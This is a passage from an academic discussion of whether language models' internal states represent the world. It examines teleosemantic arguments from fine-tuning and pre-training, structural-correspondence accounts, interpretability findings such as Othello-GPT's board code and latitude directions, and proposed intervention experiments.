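Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence for a suitable history of selection comes from fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adapt the model to standards such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. In a common method called direct preference optimisation, people compare two answers to the same question. Call the preferred answer $y_+$ and the rejected one $y_-$. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability it gave before fine-tuning. Each comparison adds

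$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

to the total that training minimises. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. The total falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Suppose that, during training, judges rank a model's answers only by how true they are. They prefer an answer that puts Cairo at 30° north to one that puts it at 40°. An internal state that carries information about Cairo's latitude helps the model give the preferred answer, so training tends to preserve or strengthen that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state has the function of tracking a fact about the world. A state can have this function and sometimes fail to perform it, which provides the standard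 for error that a theory of representation needs.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning contributes little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states represent anything are independent questions, because many simple organisms have states that represent something, and a system could produce impressive outputs without any such states.

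Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a related problem. If a model was already as good as fine-tuning could make it, fine-tuning would leave its weights unchanged. There would then be two identical models, one with reference and one without, which Søgaard finds absurd given how often people copy language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept similar consequences. They hold that if a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model, its states would refer to nothing because it has no history. Teleosemantic theories standardly have this consequence, and not everyone is willing to accept it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an account that does not rely on such histories.

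Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about fine-tuning, their argument does not apply to the models behind the board, map and colour findings. Othello-GPT, the chess and taxi models, BERT and GPT-Neo were not fine-tuned for accuracy. For these models, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to rely on their more tentative claims about pre-training.

### When prediction alone might be enough

Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network with limited capacity can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising every description. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training can therefore select states that track whatever produced the text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal code for the board helps it predict legal moves. They hold that the code's function is to carry information about the board. They expect pre-training to select such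 states only in limited domains, and games are especially favourable because fixed rules determine which moves are legal.

The argument from efficient prediction seems good for boards but weaker for maps. Efficient prediction favours the variable that best predicts the text, which in Othello is the board position or something equivalent to it. But what people write about a town depends on where they believe it is, and its real latitude affects the text only through those beliefs.

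In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, a prompt paired colour names with screen codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a task in which the world sets the standard of success. But GPT-3 did almost as well in a rotated colour space, so the pairs in the prompt, rather than real colours, set the standard there.

Their account does not require constancy. They regard the traditional worry about exactly what a state represents as misguided, because they judge a theory of content by how well it explains behaviour. In a text-only model, however, a state that carries information about Cairo also carries information about what writers believe and about the words they use. Training selected the state for tracking Cairo by tracking sentences, just as evolution selected the toad's visual system for responding to worms by responding to light. Both of their conditions can therefore hold for the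 city, the beliefs and the words. The conditions explain how a state could be about the city, but something further, such as constancy, is needed to show that it is about the city rather than the sentences.

### Matches that the model exploits

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams examines a theory of representation that doesn't seem to require a causal chain. A street map can represent a city because the relations between its points preserve the relations between places. If the same holds for a model's internal states, the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts may not matter.

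However, matches of this kind are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids by chance, and this would explain nothing about the frog. A model's states might also match word statistics that happen to match the world, which would make their match with the world a side effect. Williams therefore counts a match only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

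Experiments can show that a model's processing responds to relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Williams describes a 2024 study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had language models name the capitals of countries, and isolated a vector that moved a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector for other countries often made the model answer with the correct capital, or at least made that answer more probable, but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

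It is harder to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the most probable next word, because people still write "Warsaw".

Williams decides between such tasks by asking what reinforced the model's behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small dark flying things because these were usually flies, so a snap succeeds only if it catches a fly. Pre-training reinforced probable words whether or not they made true statements. In fine-tuning with human feedback, judges preferred some answers for being honest or helpful, so truth helped shape the model's behaviour.

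On this account, even a model whose only task is to predict words might use facts about the world along the way. Asked to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then move away from it. But it might also rely directly on which words go together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, in which researchers strengthen the match with the world and the match with word statistics separately and compare the effects. If $G$ is the pattern of distances between the model's states for a set of cities, $W$ the pattern of real distances, and $S$ the pattern in the statistics, the two edits could be written as

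$$G_W = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon W \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_S = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon S$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. If the model exploits the match with the world, moving towards $W$ should improve its performance more. For a model that has only been pre-trained, better performance means giving higher probabilities to the words that people actually write. For a fine-tuned model it means giving truer answers.

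The experiment is informative only where $W$ and $S$ differ. Williams expects many such cases among countries and capitals, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

Chen and colleagues' edits to city coordinates come close to what Williams has in mind, but he finds two shortcomings. First, they scored the models' answers against the true country. Neither model had been fine-tuned with human feedback, so they should have measured how probable the answers were in text. Second, they changed only how well the models' internal states matched real locations. To show that the models exploit this match, they also needed to make a similar change to the match with word statistics and compare the effects.

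Such a comparison now looks feasible, because the word vectors in Barenholtz's study could supply $S$. However, a pre-trained model succeeds to the extent that its probabilities match those of real text in every context, so no edit could show that the world explains its success better than the complete pattern of word use does. The experiment can therefore only compare the world with simpler patterns, such as how often two names occur together.

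By this standard, the board code is the most convincing finding. Editing it changes the predicted moves, and the moves are legal to the extent that the code matches the board. An even closer test would be to edit the code towards a record of who placed each disc, ignoring captures, and see whether performance got worse. The question is open for maps. For colours, the evidence is only what Williams calls a modest match, and no colour study has tested whether a model uses it.

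Williams doesn't mention constancy, but it fits his proposal well. Astana and Nur-Sultan name the same place, so the distance between them in $W$ is zero. In $S$ they are different words that occur in texts from different years, near different words. Making a model's internal states for the two names more alike would therefore strengthen the match with the world and weaken the match with word statistics. If this improved the model's answers about the city's climate or neighbours, it would be evidence that the model exploits the match with the world.

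### Beliefs in place of facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, accepts the teleosemantic standard for the sake of argument and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, which people express in text and in their judgments of a model's answers.

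The formula for direct preference optimisation contains only the model's probabilities and the judges' choices, so the world can influence this stage of training only through those choices. If the judges all believe something false, training favours the falsehood.

We can separate text, belief and fact by adding an invented case to Williams's story about Poland. In the invented case, most texts repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but the judges know that it isn't.

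| Standard | Capital of Poland | Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable text | Warsaw | Yes |
| Judges' beliefs | Warsaw | No |
| Facts | Kraków | No |

In the Great Wall case, fine-tuning moves the model from repeating what texts usually say to stating the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière have cases like this in mind. In the Poland case, fine-tuning would reinforce "Warsaw", because the judges believe that Warsaw is still the capital. Together, the cases suggest that fine-tuning rewards agreement with the judges, who are usually but not always right.

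Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges prefer an answer because they think it is true, and that the judges' beliefs have the function of tracking the world. A state selected for tracking those beliefs would then also be selected for tracking the facts behind them. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the distality problem, with the judges' beliefs as one more thing the state could represent. Schulte's immediacy condition would favour the beliefs over the facts.

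The ICML argument is also weaker where training does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, developers can reward a model when a program it has written passes a set of tests. Someone chose the tests, but whether the program passes depends on what it does when it runs. States that help the model write working programs could therefore have the function of tracking how programs behave. This would not show that any state has the function of tracking the latitude of Cairo, because no such test measures it.

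The claim about pre-training depends on what "co-occurrence statistics" means. If it means counts of which words occur near which, research on static word embeddings gives the claim good support. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses one algorithm for producing these embeddings and concludes that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, a map found in such vectors represents word use, even if it happens to resemble the Earth.

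Co-occurrence counts can't account for the board code in Othello-GPT, because the same moves in a different order can leave a disc with a different owner, and the model distinguishes such games. They also don't explain all the geographic information in Llama-2, since some geographic order within countries remained after Barenholtz removed what one set of word vectors could predict. If "co-occurrence statistics" instead covers every regularity in token sequences, these findings don't refute the claim, but it is much less informative. An Othello position is itself a regularity in move sequences, so an internal state could represent both the position and the regularity.

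Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, instead classifies a state by what later processing responds to, regardless of the state's complexity. A state is a statistical encoding if later processing responds only to its position among other statistics, but it can be a representation in a stronger sense if later processing responds to what it is about. This is hard to test because editing the board code changes both its statistical position and its supposed content.

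Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), disagree with the ICML paper about selection. They argue that training is the kind of process teleosemantics requires, and that studies of colour and direction show the structural match that other theories require. The colour results seem too weak to support the second claim, since a static word embedding matched CIELAB almost as well as BERT did.

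The difference between beliefs and facts also matters least for colour. If colours are dispositions to look a certain way to people, a state that tracked human judgments made under normal conditions would track the colour, or something very close to it. A town's latitude, by contrast, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

Constancy across different wordings would be evidence against the claim that a pre-trained model represents only word counts, but not against the claim about beliefs, because people who call a city by different names can share the same belief about where it is. According to the ICML paper, a system can also be competent at tasks concerning the world, and even understand, without having states that are directed at the world. If so, good performance cannot refute the paper's view of what the states represent.

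### Reference from similar structures

Søgaard thinks that both pre-trained and fine-tuned models can refer to things, and he argues this partly from the structure of their internal states. An invented example shows how structure could connect words with things without labelled examples. Suppose that in a language model the states for "dog" and "wolf" are 2 units apart, those for "wolf" and "car" 5, and those for "dog" and "car" 6. A vision model has three unlabelled groups of pictures, P, Q and R, with P and R 2 units apart, P and Q 5, and Q and R 6. The distances match only if P is wolves, Q is cars and R is dogs.

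Researchers have used similarities of this kind to match words in two languages without a dictionary, and to align language models with vision models. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words. That seems doubtful, because if words relate to one another in similar ways in English and German, those relations alone could be enough to align the two languages. The fact that people live in the same world would explain the similarity well, but the alignment itself compares one set of relations with another.

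Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak from strong reference. A model has weak reference if its states can be aligned with another representation of the world, such as a vision model's. Strong reference would connect its states with the world itself. He claims empirical support for at least weak reference.

A structure can also fit more than one assignment. If all three distances in the example were equal, any assignment would fit. A circle of evenly spaced hues can be turned without changing the distances, so its shape does not determine which point is red. The relations between the squares of an Othello board are also the same in its mirror image. A map of the world's cities is much less regular, so fewer assignments fit it.

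Søgaard thinks matching structure is a natural way to fix the reference of colour terms, while proper names depend more on chains of communication. Someone is called James because people gave him that name and others picked it up, whether or not he fits any description. The evidence fits this view poorly, because the structural match is weak for colours and considerably better for places, whose names would not need it.

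If chains of communication are enough for a name to refer, a model's use of "Cairo" can refer to Cairo without constancy or a map, even if the model's latitude code is wrong or missing. But when a researcher finds a direction for latitude in the activations, the history of the name "Cairo" does not establish what that direction represents.

### Text as a source of perceptual signal

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, suggests that reading and perceiving may be less distinct than they seem. Perception begins with sensitivity to something that carries information about the surroundings, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. Yetman argues that human text carries enough information about the world to play this role, and that recent language models are sensitive to it in the right way. Yetman means to show only that the models' symbols could be grounded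 without images or sound, not that the models perceive anything.

This proposal needs constancy more than the others do. Burge holds, in his account of smell, that sensitivity to a signal is not enough for representation. If text is like light, then to represent things a model has to separate their properties from the way the text presents them.

The analogy with light is imperfect. A worm has to be present to reflect light into a toad's eye, but as Williams points out in a related discussion, people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. What someone writes about a town depends on the town and on the writer's knowledge, purpose and honesty. The text alone does not determine how much each factor contributed, just as the light reaching the eye does not determine how much is due to the surface and how much to the illumination.

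This suggests a demanding form of constancy for text-only models, in which the state for a given fact stays the same even when writers differ in reliability. Suppose a prompt contains a letter from a traveller who always places towns two degrees too far north. If the letter puts an invented town at 52°, the model should use 52° when it writes the traveller's next letter, but 50° when it works out the length of the town's winter days. A model with only one state for "the latitude in the text" could not do both, but one that also had a separate state for the traveller's error could. Intervening on that separate state should change the latitudes in the letters but not the calculated length of the days.

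A similar test could use facts that support one another. Suppose many texts put a real town at 52°, but others say it lies about 110 km due north of a place at 49°. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the distance implies the town is at about 50°. If the model's state matched the implied latitude, neither the most common figure nor what most people believe would explain the match. A sceptic could still say the state tracks what the texts imply when taken together, but this would be hard to distinguish from tracking the town's actual position, except where the texts were consistently wrong.
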